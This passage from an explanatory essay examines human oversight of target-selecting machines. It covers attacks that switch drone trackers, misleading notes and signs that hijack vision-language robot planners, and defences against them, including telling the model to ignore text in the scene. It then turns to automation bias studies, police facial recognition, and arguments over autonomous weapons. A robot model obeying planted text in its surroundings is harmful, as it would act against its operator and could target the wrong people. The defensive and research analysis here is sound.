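Against *Banshee*, increasing the camera's frame rate from 30 to 60 frames a second reduced the number of switches in simulation, because the picture moves less between frames. Li and colleagues also suggest soundproofing the motion sensors, or comparing their readings with the movement visible in the picture. They did not test either, and they warn that a capable attacker might evade the comparison.

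Misleading notes are easier to stop, at least in tabletop tests. Samarakoon and colleagues measured how often the notes still worked against each of three defences.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model again whether the plan follows the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
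| Covering all text before the model sees the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the defences interfered with this task, but it required no reading. Covering all text would seriously handicap a robot that fetches medicines, finds a numbered room or looks for a marked police car. The notes were also not designed to evade the defences. PercepGuard's alarm rate fell from 60.7% to 2.8% once attackers took it into account, so these results may also be too optimistic.

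Burbano and colleagues doubt that filtering text or accepting orders only from authenticated people is enough to protect a robot. On a public road, for example, a vehicle may need to obey a stranger directing traffic with a sign. A lobby is easier because only the guard has the right to change the target, so the robot could accept changes only from the guard's console. That would block false orders, but a false name badge could still make the robot pick the wrong visitor.

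### Would the operator notice in time?

An operator who is watching will notice a loss, but may have very little time to react if the drone is flying at someone. In one Mini 4 Pro flight, the controller showed the drone moving forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, a combined speed of about 5.6. At that speed, it would cover the 3 metres between its starting point and net-gun range in about half a second, and all 12 metres in just over two seconds. The operator would have a little longer than this because the drone needs time to accelerate. The shrunken box was visible on the screen throughout, but a person filming their own bicycle ride isn't looking at it.

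When an attack switches the tracker to another target, the operator has more time to react but fewer signs that something is wrong. Li and colleagues found that the tracker's confidence stayed about the same before and after the attack, so a low-confidence warning would not go off. The operator might see the picture swing, since the camera turned by up to about 30 degrees, but gusts of wind can also shake a drone's camera. If the new target looks like the old one, the operator may think the box is still on the right target.

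Misleading text is visible, and a guard who saw a sign addressed to the robot would probably be suspicious. But the guard may not be able to read it. Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese and Spanish could also mislead a driving system. The model's account of its decision might be a better warning. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, and a robot could show that reasoning to the operator before acting.

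None of these studies tested whether operators watching a screen would detect an attack. The 200 people in the umbrella study judged what a bystander would see, and Li and colleagues inferred from the tracker's confidence and the modest camera movement that a switch is hard to detect. In the closest experiment, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), people helped to detect false GPS signals by working out a drone's real location from its video. Those operators could compare the video with a map, but a guard who suspects that the robot has switched between two people in grey coats must rely on memory of the visitor, unless the screen still shows the picture the guard tapped.

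## When a machine proposes the target, is the person still deciding?

Suppose police cameras scan 10,000 passers-by, ten of whom are wanted. The software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. Each alert identifies someone for officers to stop, but only 9 of the 109 people flagged (8%) are wanted. The software is rarely wrong about any one passer-by, but so few are wanted that false alerts far outnumber true ones.

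An officer who checks each alert can improve on this, depending on which alerts they reject.

| What the officer does | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Rejects 70% of alerts at random | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| Rejects 70% of false alerts and keeps 90% of true ones | 8.1 | 30 | 21% |
| Rejects 92% of false alerts and keeps 90% of true ones | 8.1 | 8 | 50% |

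If the officer keeps a share *k* of the true alerts and lets through a share *f* of the false ones, then

odds after review = odds before review × *k* / *f*

The odds before review are 9 to 100, or 0.09. In the third row *k*/*f* is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the odds rise to 0.27, which is a 21% chance of being right. An officer who approves everything has *k* = *f* = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Rejecting alerts at random doesn't improve the odds either, although it might look strict in the records. Even careful review won't find the tenth wanted person, because the software never flagged them.

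People can trust a machine's nominations too much or too little. Automation bias includes acting on wrong advice (an error of commission) and failing to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, who in 1988 rejected their system's correct identification of a civilian airliner.

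The temptation to make each mistake probably depends on how often the software's alerts are true. In the example above, an officer who rejected every alert unread would be right 92% of the time but would catch nobody. If 99% of alerts were true, an officer who approved them all unread would be right 99% of the time but wouldn't protect anyone who was wrongly flagged.

### A robot that disagreed at random

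Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own identification when a robot disagrees with it. Participants took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds, each of which went like this:

1. Eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the place as enemy or civilian.
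2. One photograph came back without its symbol. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The robot gave its own opinion. It agreed with the participant in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right.
4. The participant chose again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

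The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. Nobody told them during the mission whether their choices were right. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
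| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Averaged across the second and third rows, participants' final answers matched the robot's random opinion in about 79% of rounds in the first experiment and 83% in the second. Someone who ignored the robot would have matched it in 50%. Participants gave every final answer themselves, so by Baum and Laux's definition they were in the loop throughout, but the robot's random opinion strongly influenced their answers. After a disagreement, participants also reversed 61.9% of their decisions to fire or withdraw in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

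Accuracy fell to about 50% only in the rounds in which the robot disagreed, although in UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release about the experiments, that figure appears to cover all final choices. Accuracy fell less over all rounds, probably to about 63% in the first experiment, because people almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized android in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it on a screen. In the second, people changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot that used gestures and facial expressions, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a box with cameras that gave its answers as text. A plain label on a guard's monitor may therefore be nearly as persuasive as a talking robot.

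The participants may have been reasonable to change their answers, as people should when an adviser who really is better at a task disagrees with them. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. They also had little evidence of their own, only the memory of a picture shown for less than a second.

The participants' one clue that the robot was guessing was how often it disagreed with them. A guessing robot would disagree in half the rounds, while a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in about 32% of rounds (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90). Over 12 rounds, that is six disagreements compared with about four, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The participants' basic mistake was to credit the robot with an ability that nobody had demonstrated, after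 it had warned them that it could be wrong.

In the first experiment, people who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it, so less confident people were more likely to give way. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the agreement was random and gave them no information. A guard who feels surer after the software draws a box around the person who looks like the right one may likewise have no more reason to be sure than before.

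Some results are more encouraging. Participants were less likely to abandon a correct identification than a wrong one, so they were still using their own memory. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it.

The researchers designed the task to make the stakes feel serious, and they say it does not resemble real military procedures. The participants were students and members of the public, and the task was difficult but not particularly stressful. Holbrook and colleagues want it repeated with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. The result applies most directly to people who have to decide from memory, such as a guard whose robot has lost the visitor and now displays a picture of a stranger in a grey coat with the question "Is this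 the visitor?" It applies less to a guard who can see the original picture beside the new one.

### Cadets who could check the advice

Kahn and colleagues gave people a task they could solve themselves, at least in the easier rounds. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to classify it as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

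The advice came from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser in some rounds as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and in others as still undergoing it. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer. Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier rounds and five harder ones, in which one of the three features might be completely hidden.

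The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets switched their answer in 6.5% of rounds and the young adults in 11.6%. These rates include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the 58.3% in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, which covers only disagreements.

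The paper's table of descriptive statistics gives much higher switching rates, 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for young adults. This is partly because the table leaves out the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, but counting those rounds as "no switch" would lower the figures only to about 0.12 and 0.20. These are still roughly twice the lower rates, as they would be if the lower rates counted only switches after right advice, or only those after wrong advice, but divided them by all rounds. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison between the groups holds either way, because the cadets' rate is between 56 and 61% of the young adults' rate in both sets of figures.

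For automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at advice from the algorithm in the easier rounds.

| | Cadets | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets' 44.4% rate of rejecting right advice is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, though Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. The number of rounds is about what one would expect if the table included every easier round with advice from the algorithm, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. In that case, people who were right from the start, received right advice and kept their answer would count as having rejected it. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds would have had right advice, and the 229 "rejections" would be nearly 90% of those.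 Since the cadets had scored 77% in practice, most of these "rejections" probably came from cadets who already agreed with the algorithm.

The same problem makes automation bias look rarer than it was. In a model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and young adults 18.2%. These figures include people who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and had no right answer to give up. If participants did as well in these rounds as in practice, where cadets were right 77% of the time and young adults 52%, then cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers (8.3/77) and young adults about 35% (18.2/52). These are rough estimates, and practice had no time limit. But even 35% is well below the share of identifications that participants reversed in the drone experiments, perhaps because participants here could compare the aircraft with a guide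 instead of relying on memory.

Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped the cadets do better, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The young adults' practice score was barely better than chance, so many may have had little confidence in their own answers. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and background in AI. But the cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022. The study couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who got no advice had no second chance to answer.

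The cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). For the young adults, the figures were almost identical (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it's better than ignoring the information. But in the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Giving more weight to an adviser described as well tested helps only if the description is true, so a guard who does this relies on the software's brochure being accurate.

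### Does expertise help?

Students and crowd workers may not represent people who do a job every day. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI systems that recommend conclusions to people. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited crowd workers online for tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling the topics of medical articles.

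All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Other studies of experts on familiar tasks did find a bias, but it was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the bias in the literature may come from participants who had no reason to check the recommendations. Crowd workers, for example, earn more by finishing quickly, and checking slows them down.

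This is suggestive, but it comes from a few studies that also differed in software and task difficulty. It is also unclear which tasks count as familiar for the guard in the lobby. The guard knows the building and who is expected, and should easily notice if the machine nominates the receptionist as the visitor. Deciding whether two pictures of a stranger show the same face is a different skill, and ten years of working in a lobby may not improve it.

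According to the survey, searching through images is also tiring, and tired people tend to look only at what the software has highlighted. If the software boxes five of the six people in the lobby, a tired guard may overlook the sixth. The survey also includes evidence that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. In both experiments described above, participants had to make a choice before they received any advice. On rung 3 of the ladder, the box is already around somebody when the guard looks at the screen, so the experiments may understate how often a guard would accept the software's suggestion.

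### Police officers and facial recognition

In live facial recognition, a machine proposes targets to a person. Software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and police officers decide whether to stop anyone it flags. The University of Essex reviewed London's early trials in 2019. Since then, according to SE Londoner, the share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts that were false has fallen from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

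The technology led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the latest annual figures in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The software wrongly flagged ten people, and officers arrested none of them. They spoke briefly to six and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. If the 0.56% refers to the same period, there were about 1,800 alerts in all.

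These results are far better than those in the opening example, mostly because the software produces far fewer false alerts. The officers' contribution is harder to measure. If they left four people alone because they saw the alerts were wrong, they caught 40% of the false alerts by looking, compared with 70% in the example. With only ten false alerts, the true rate could be from about 17% to 69% (95% Wilson interval). Officers may also have lost some of the four in the crowd.

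The officers resolved the other six cases by talking to people, which gave them new evidence and gave those people a chance to object. Neither the students in the drone experiment nor a guard with a single camera picture could get such evidence. A robot that quietly follows somebody across a lobby gives that person no chance to object, so a mistaken approval could last until the guard notices it.

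Even talking to the person doesn't always correct the mistake. SE Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, although he showed them several identity documents. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, and he later brought a legal challenge. The officers had strong evidence that the software was wrong but continued to act as if it were right, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

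More accurate software could make this kind of mistake more likely when a false alert does occur. At the 2025 rate, an officer who assumes that every alert is correct will be right more than 99% of the time, and may seldom see a false one. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The total number of mistakes can still fall, because there are fewer false alerts to approve. But a person whom the software wrongly flags may find it harder to convince anyone of the error.

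Mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the comparison also depends on who walked past the cameras. The officers who review the alerts are the main protection against any such bias in the software, but only if they are willing to disbelieve an alert.

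Two newer deployments show how much the results depend on the number of wanted people in the crowd. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture, and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force plans to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). British Transport Police, which polices the railways, spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

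At the 1% error rate in the opening example, the rail trial would have produced about 5,000 false alerts instead of one. But suppose only one person in those 500,000 had been on the watchlist, and the software had a 90% chance of flagging that person. The police could then expect 0.9 true alerts for every false one, so even this very accurate software's alerts would be wrong slightly more often than right. An officer who has learned to trust the alerts on a busy street could be badly misled at a quiet station.

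All these figures describe alerts the software produced. They don't include how many wanted people it missed or how many true alerts officers wrongly dismissed. If a force published both numbers, readers could calculate *k* and *f* and see what its officers add.

### When people choose the threshold instead

Israel's military used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected combatants as potential targets, and how much people decided is disputed. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, think this account is probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

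The approvals can't have involved much checking if the early reports are right. If Kahn and colleagues are right, people made an important decision when they set the acceptable level of confidence. That decision determines how many people the system wrongly nominates, and commanders can be answerable for it. But it covers a whole population and is made before anyone has considered a particular individual, so somebody still has to designate each target, with enough time and information to reject the nomination.

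The same division of labour is possible in the lobby, where the stakes are much lower. A manager might set the robot to propose anyone whose face matches a visitor's pass with a score above 0.8. That human choice affects how many wrong people the guard is shown each day, but it doesn't settle whether the person now at the desk is the visitor.

### Is a human approver enough?

Companies and public agencies often present human approval as the safeguard against a machine's mistakes. In their attack on "humanwashing", Wilson and colleagues draw on Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms. Worse, he argues, these policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

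In the opening example, a police force could buy the software, assign an officer to approve each alert and announce that a human makes every decision. When officers stop the wrong person, the force can blame whoever approved the alert, even though 100 of the software's 109 alerts were wrong. Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under European data-protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated means, so a token approver may also give the force a legal advantage by taking those rights away.

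Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations also tended to lose when the AI was better than the person and to gain when it wasn't. Adding a human approver might therefore help a more accurate system less, or even make its results worse.

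That is a serious objection to adding an approver purely for accuracy, but the comparison is strict. Suppose a guard alone picks the right visitor 80% of the time, the software alone 95%, and the two together 92%. The combination counts as a loss because it does worse than the software alone, even though it does much better than the guard alone. An average score can also hide a worthwhile trade-off. The officer in the third row of the opening table loses about one true alert in ten but spares 70 innocent people from being stopped. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to stop an innocent person and how dangerous the wanted people are, which an accuracy score doesn't take into account.

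A guard's approval could be worth having even if the guard is no better than the software at estimating whether a face matches a pass, because the software can't settle whether the robot should follow that person at all. If a visitor has asked to be left alone or is in distress, the guard can take this into account and has the authority to act on it.

Some evidence also supports those who think approval can work. In one year, police in London arrested nobody over a false alert. Cadets rarely followed wrong advice, and experts on familiar tasks showed little bias. Even Wilson and colleagues accept that people and machines can complement each other in a carefully designed system.

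Whether approval works depends heavily on workload. If 10,000 people pass the cameras in an hour, the officer in the opening example gets 109 alerts and has 33 seconds for each, with no breaks. Employers often buy such systems so that fewer people can do more. Kahn and colleagues report that one US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with just 20. If the amount of work is the same, each person has a hundred times as much of it. The software may do most of that work well, but people will have less time to question its nominations unless somebody deliberately protects that time.

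The approval rate is easy to record, but it doesn't show whether a guard is catching mistakes. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals and 10 are wrong. One guard rejects exactly those 10, while another rejects 10 good ones. Both approved 99%, but only the first caught any mistakes. Their manager can't tell them apart without finding out afterwards which proposals were wrong. If nobody does that, a guard may check every target without anyone knowing whether the checks work.

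It also matters whether the person had a target in mind before the machine proposed one. If the guard has just spoken to the visitor at the desk and asked the robot to escort them, the guard can reject a box around the courier at a glance. But if the software also decides that somebody needs an escort, the guard has nobody in mind to compare with the box, and pressing "yes" may mean only that the guard saw no reason to object.

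## Why do people object to systems that choose their own targets?

Critics of systems that choose their own targets raise five main objections. They argue that the machine will pick wrong targets, that nobody will be answerable for its choices, that being targeted by a machine degrades people, that such systems let one person act against far too many others, and that they can intimidate people who have done nothing wrong.

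Nearly all of this debate is about weapons. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out that a criticism of one kind of military AI doesn't always apply to another. Such criticisms are even less likely to apply to a robot that escorts visitors. The weapons that worry critics most barely exist yet, although some air-defence systems have been able to fire automatically for decades. According to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, but some experts think weapons that choose whom to kill are only months away.

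### Error: what the sensors miss

The argument from error is the simplest of the five:

1. Whether someone is a proper target depends partly on what they intend and what is going on around them.
2. Sensors record how people look and move, which often isn't enough for software to work out the rest.
3. A machine that selects targets will therefore pick some people it should have left alone, with nobody there to stop it.

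The Geneva Conventions protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told NPR that current machines don't understand signs of injury or surrender the way a person does. In the lobby, a visitor who needs an escort and a courier who needs a signature may stand at the desk in the same way, and the receptionist tells them apart by talking to them.

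The best reply to the objection that software misses context is that people miss it too. A guard who watches through the robot's camera sees no more than the software does, and may be tired or in a hurry. The objection is therefore strongest when the person knows something the sensors can't record, such as who is expected that morning. It also depends on facts that can change. If a machine made fewer mistakes than people at some task, the same reasoning would support letting the machine choose.

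A low average error rate can hide the risk that many robots fail at once. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a 1% chance per day of following the wrong person. If their mistakes are independent, about ten robots follow the wrong person each day. If they all share one fault, there may be no mistakes for 99 days and then 1,000 on the same day. The average is the same in both cases, but the second would hardly ever happen with a thousand human guards.

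### Responsibility: who answers for the choice

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning can do neither very well, so some of its actions may be nobody's responsibility. Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this idea to war in *Killer Robots*:

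1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The programmers may have warned that it could choose unexpected targets. The commander neither chose the target nor could have predicted it. Punishing a machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer.
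4. Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, so using the weapon is wrong.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject the third step. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of such a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. A commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon is responsible for that risk, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for letting it loose.

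This reply works well for deployment, but it doesn't fully cover the choice of a particular person. Suppose the building manager sets the robot to accompany anyone who looks lost, and it follows a woman through three corridors. The manager can answer for the rule, but no person judged that she looked lost, and nobody can tell her why the robot classified her that way.

An operator who approves hundreds of alerts without checking them would close the responsibility gap only formally. For unarmed robots, the law could also solve much of the problem by making owners pay for any damage, whether or not they were at fault. Compensation works for a broken vase or a missed meeting, but it answers Sparrow's argument much less well because his first premise concerns killing.

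### Dignity: a person as a data pattern

Peter Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that people must not delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a similar concern in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. A version of their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who decides to kill a person owes it to them to consider them as a human being and to grasp what their death would mean.
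2. A machine can match data about a person to a pattern, but it can do neither of these things.
3. A machine that selects a person to kill therefore wrongs them, even if a conscientious soldier would have made the same choice.

This objection would hold even for a machine that never made a mistake. It probably comes closest to what the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, meant when he said that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would be "crossing a moral red line".

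Defenders of these weapons reply that much ordinary killing in war involves no such consideration. An artillery crew that shells a map reference knows nothing about the people there. A civilian in a war zone might also prefer a machine that is less likely to kill them by mistake over a soldier who reflects first. Critics can answer that the artillery crew could at least have thought about the people and refused to fire. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how many additional mistaken deaths, if any, would be acceptable in order to have a human make the decision.

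This argument depends on lethal force more than the others do. Robots treat people as data whenever they steer around them in a corridor, and people don't mind. A weaker version may apply when a security robot follows a stranger because their walk matched a profile. The stranger might well find it demeaning to be followed when nobody had a reason to suspect them in particular.

### Scale: one person with many machines

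Killing many people with rifles has always required many people to fire them, some of whom may refuse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that autonomous weapons remove this limit, because one person could launch a very large number of them without anyone supervising each one. If he is right, and the need for many willing people restrains mass killing, these weapons would make it easier. NPR reports that human rights groups worry about swarms programmed to kill everyone in a red sweater or everyone who speaks a certain language.

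Requiring a person to designate every target would limit how quickly targets could be chosen. If a careful choice takes 30 seconds, 10,000 choices take about 83 hours of an operator's time, while a machine that selects its own targets needs no operator time for these choices.

But requiring a human to choose each target restrains people only if they choose carefully. At one second each, one person could approve 10,000 proposals in under three hours. A US Army corps that matched the work of a 2,000-person cell with 20 people still had human operators. Terrorists would also ignore the rule, so the argument supports controlling who can buy such machines at least as much as it supports rules about how armies use them.

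Scale is also a concern in surveillance. Following one person around the clock takes a team of police officers working in shifts, which has always limited how many people a force can follow. With robots that choose and follow people by themselves, a force could follow thousands. These concerns don't apply to a cart that follows only the worker who asked it to.

### Surveillance: a robot that decides whom to watch

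A robot that decides whom to watch chooses them by cues such as clothing, posture or companions. These cues often correlate with religion, ethnicity or political views, so the robot may single out a group even if its designers didn't intend it to. People who know this may stay away from places and gatherings where they have a right to be, even if the robot only watches.

There is some evidence for this discouragement, though not from robots. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, even though reading them was lawful and nobody had threatened the readers. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, raised a related worry in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, warning that AI can combine scattered,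 harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The most persuasive reply to the objection that these systems discriminate is that guards discriminate too, and software is easier to test. An auditor can show a program 10,000 pictures and compare how often it picks people from different groups, while a guard who follows people on a hunch leaves no comparable record. This is an advantage if the owner allows audits.

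A robot that followed one protester in ten, chosen at random, would be fair but would still discourage people from protesting. An official who picked out protesters by hand would discourage them too. Leaving the choice to a person limits how many people the robots can follow and gives the public somebody to complain about, but it doesn't make the surveillance harmless.

The table shows how far each objection applies without lethal force.

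| Objection | Robots that only follow or watch | Armed robots |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Applies, but people can usually correct the mistake | Applies, and the mistake may be permanent |
| Responsibility | Applies to blame, while compensation covers much of the harm | Applies fully |
| Dignity | Applies weakly, and only to strangers | Applies fully |
| Scale | Applies to watching, hardly at all to following a willing user | Applies fully |
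| Surveillance | Applies fully to watching strangers | Applies before anyone fires |

### The case for letting the machine choose

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that soldiers shoot the wrong people partly because they are frightened or angry. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire until the situation is clear. It might also combine information from more sensors than a person could, and report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin cites a US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians. He argues that robots would only have to behave better than human soldiers, not perfectly.

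Arkin was writing about machines that engineers might build one day, and he later supported a moratorium until such machines could meet his standard. His point about fear also supports autonomous selection less than it seems to. A remotely controlled robot has no life to protect either, and its operator may be safe in another building. If a robot can wait, there is also time to ask a person. If Arkin is right, it helps to move the frightened person out of danger, and they can still choose the target from there.

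The argument from speed is harder to answer. A crew with ten seconds before a rocket lands can't deliberate, and may not even manage to press a button. The usual compromise is for an officer to decide in advance that the system may fire at incoming rockets over a particular base during set hours. The officer can also switch it off. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow this for the defence of occupied sites. A rocket also has nobody on board who might be surrendering, so there is much less context to miss. The compromise only works if the software can tell a rocket from an aircraft.

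### Patriot, 2003: the crews trusted the machine

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Two days later another battery locked on to a US F-16. The following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

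The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defence secretary, investigated for almost a year. It found that the 40 US batteries ran largely automatically and that operators had learned in training to trust the software, MIT Technology Review reports. The system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly", and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could have warned the operators. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army had sent the batteries out expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have required that much automation.

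The heavy attacks never came. In 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to SpaceNews, or about 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. If the software had mistaken only one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and at most 18% of its alarms (9 out of 50) would have been right. The real error rate must have been far lower, since most flights never came near a battery. But the problem is the same as with the police cameras, because even a fairly accurate system can raise mostly false alarms when it searches for something very rare.

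People were involved in both shootdowns, so the incidents support the critics less clearly than they first seem to. The software misidentified the aircraft, and three people died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), the battery crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, got no answer from the Tornado's identification system, and fired in self-defence. This was rung 3 of the ladder, where a machine proposes a target and a human approves it. Human approval didn't save the Tornado, because the crew had little to go on except the machine's own symbol. The F/A-18 was shot down after an officer ordered the launchers to get ready without realising that the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired by itself, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018).

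It is also not obvious that nobody was responsible. In *Patriot Wars*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the engineering psychologist John Hawley describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. A press summary in the AI Incident Database says that a military investigation of the F/A-18 case pointed to operators at two batteries. The investigators' list also includes designers, trainers and whoever left the batteries without a link to the radar planes. Responsibility spread across so many people differs somewhat from the gap Sparrow described, though it may feel much the same to the families.

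*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators effective control and requiring more expertise from crews, and that the Defense Science Board largely agreed. Neither recommendation involved giving up automation.

### Vincennes, 1988: the crew overruled the machine

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off and headed towards it. The ship's crew mistook the plane for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

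Kahn and colleagues use the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as their example of people rejecting a machine's correct answer. According to the US Navy's investigation (1988), the ship's Aegis system recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

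Arkin cites the case as evidence for his side, because a machine wouldn't have been afraid. He calls the problem scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. The crew expected an attack, so everything the plane did looked like part of one.

Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but people decided what the altitude meant and whether to fire. An automatic version would have needed a rule for those decisions. Even with the correct altitude, it might have shot down the airliner if the rule allowed fire at any aircraft that approached a warship in a battle and ignored the ship's warnings.

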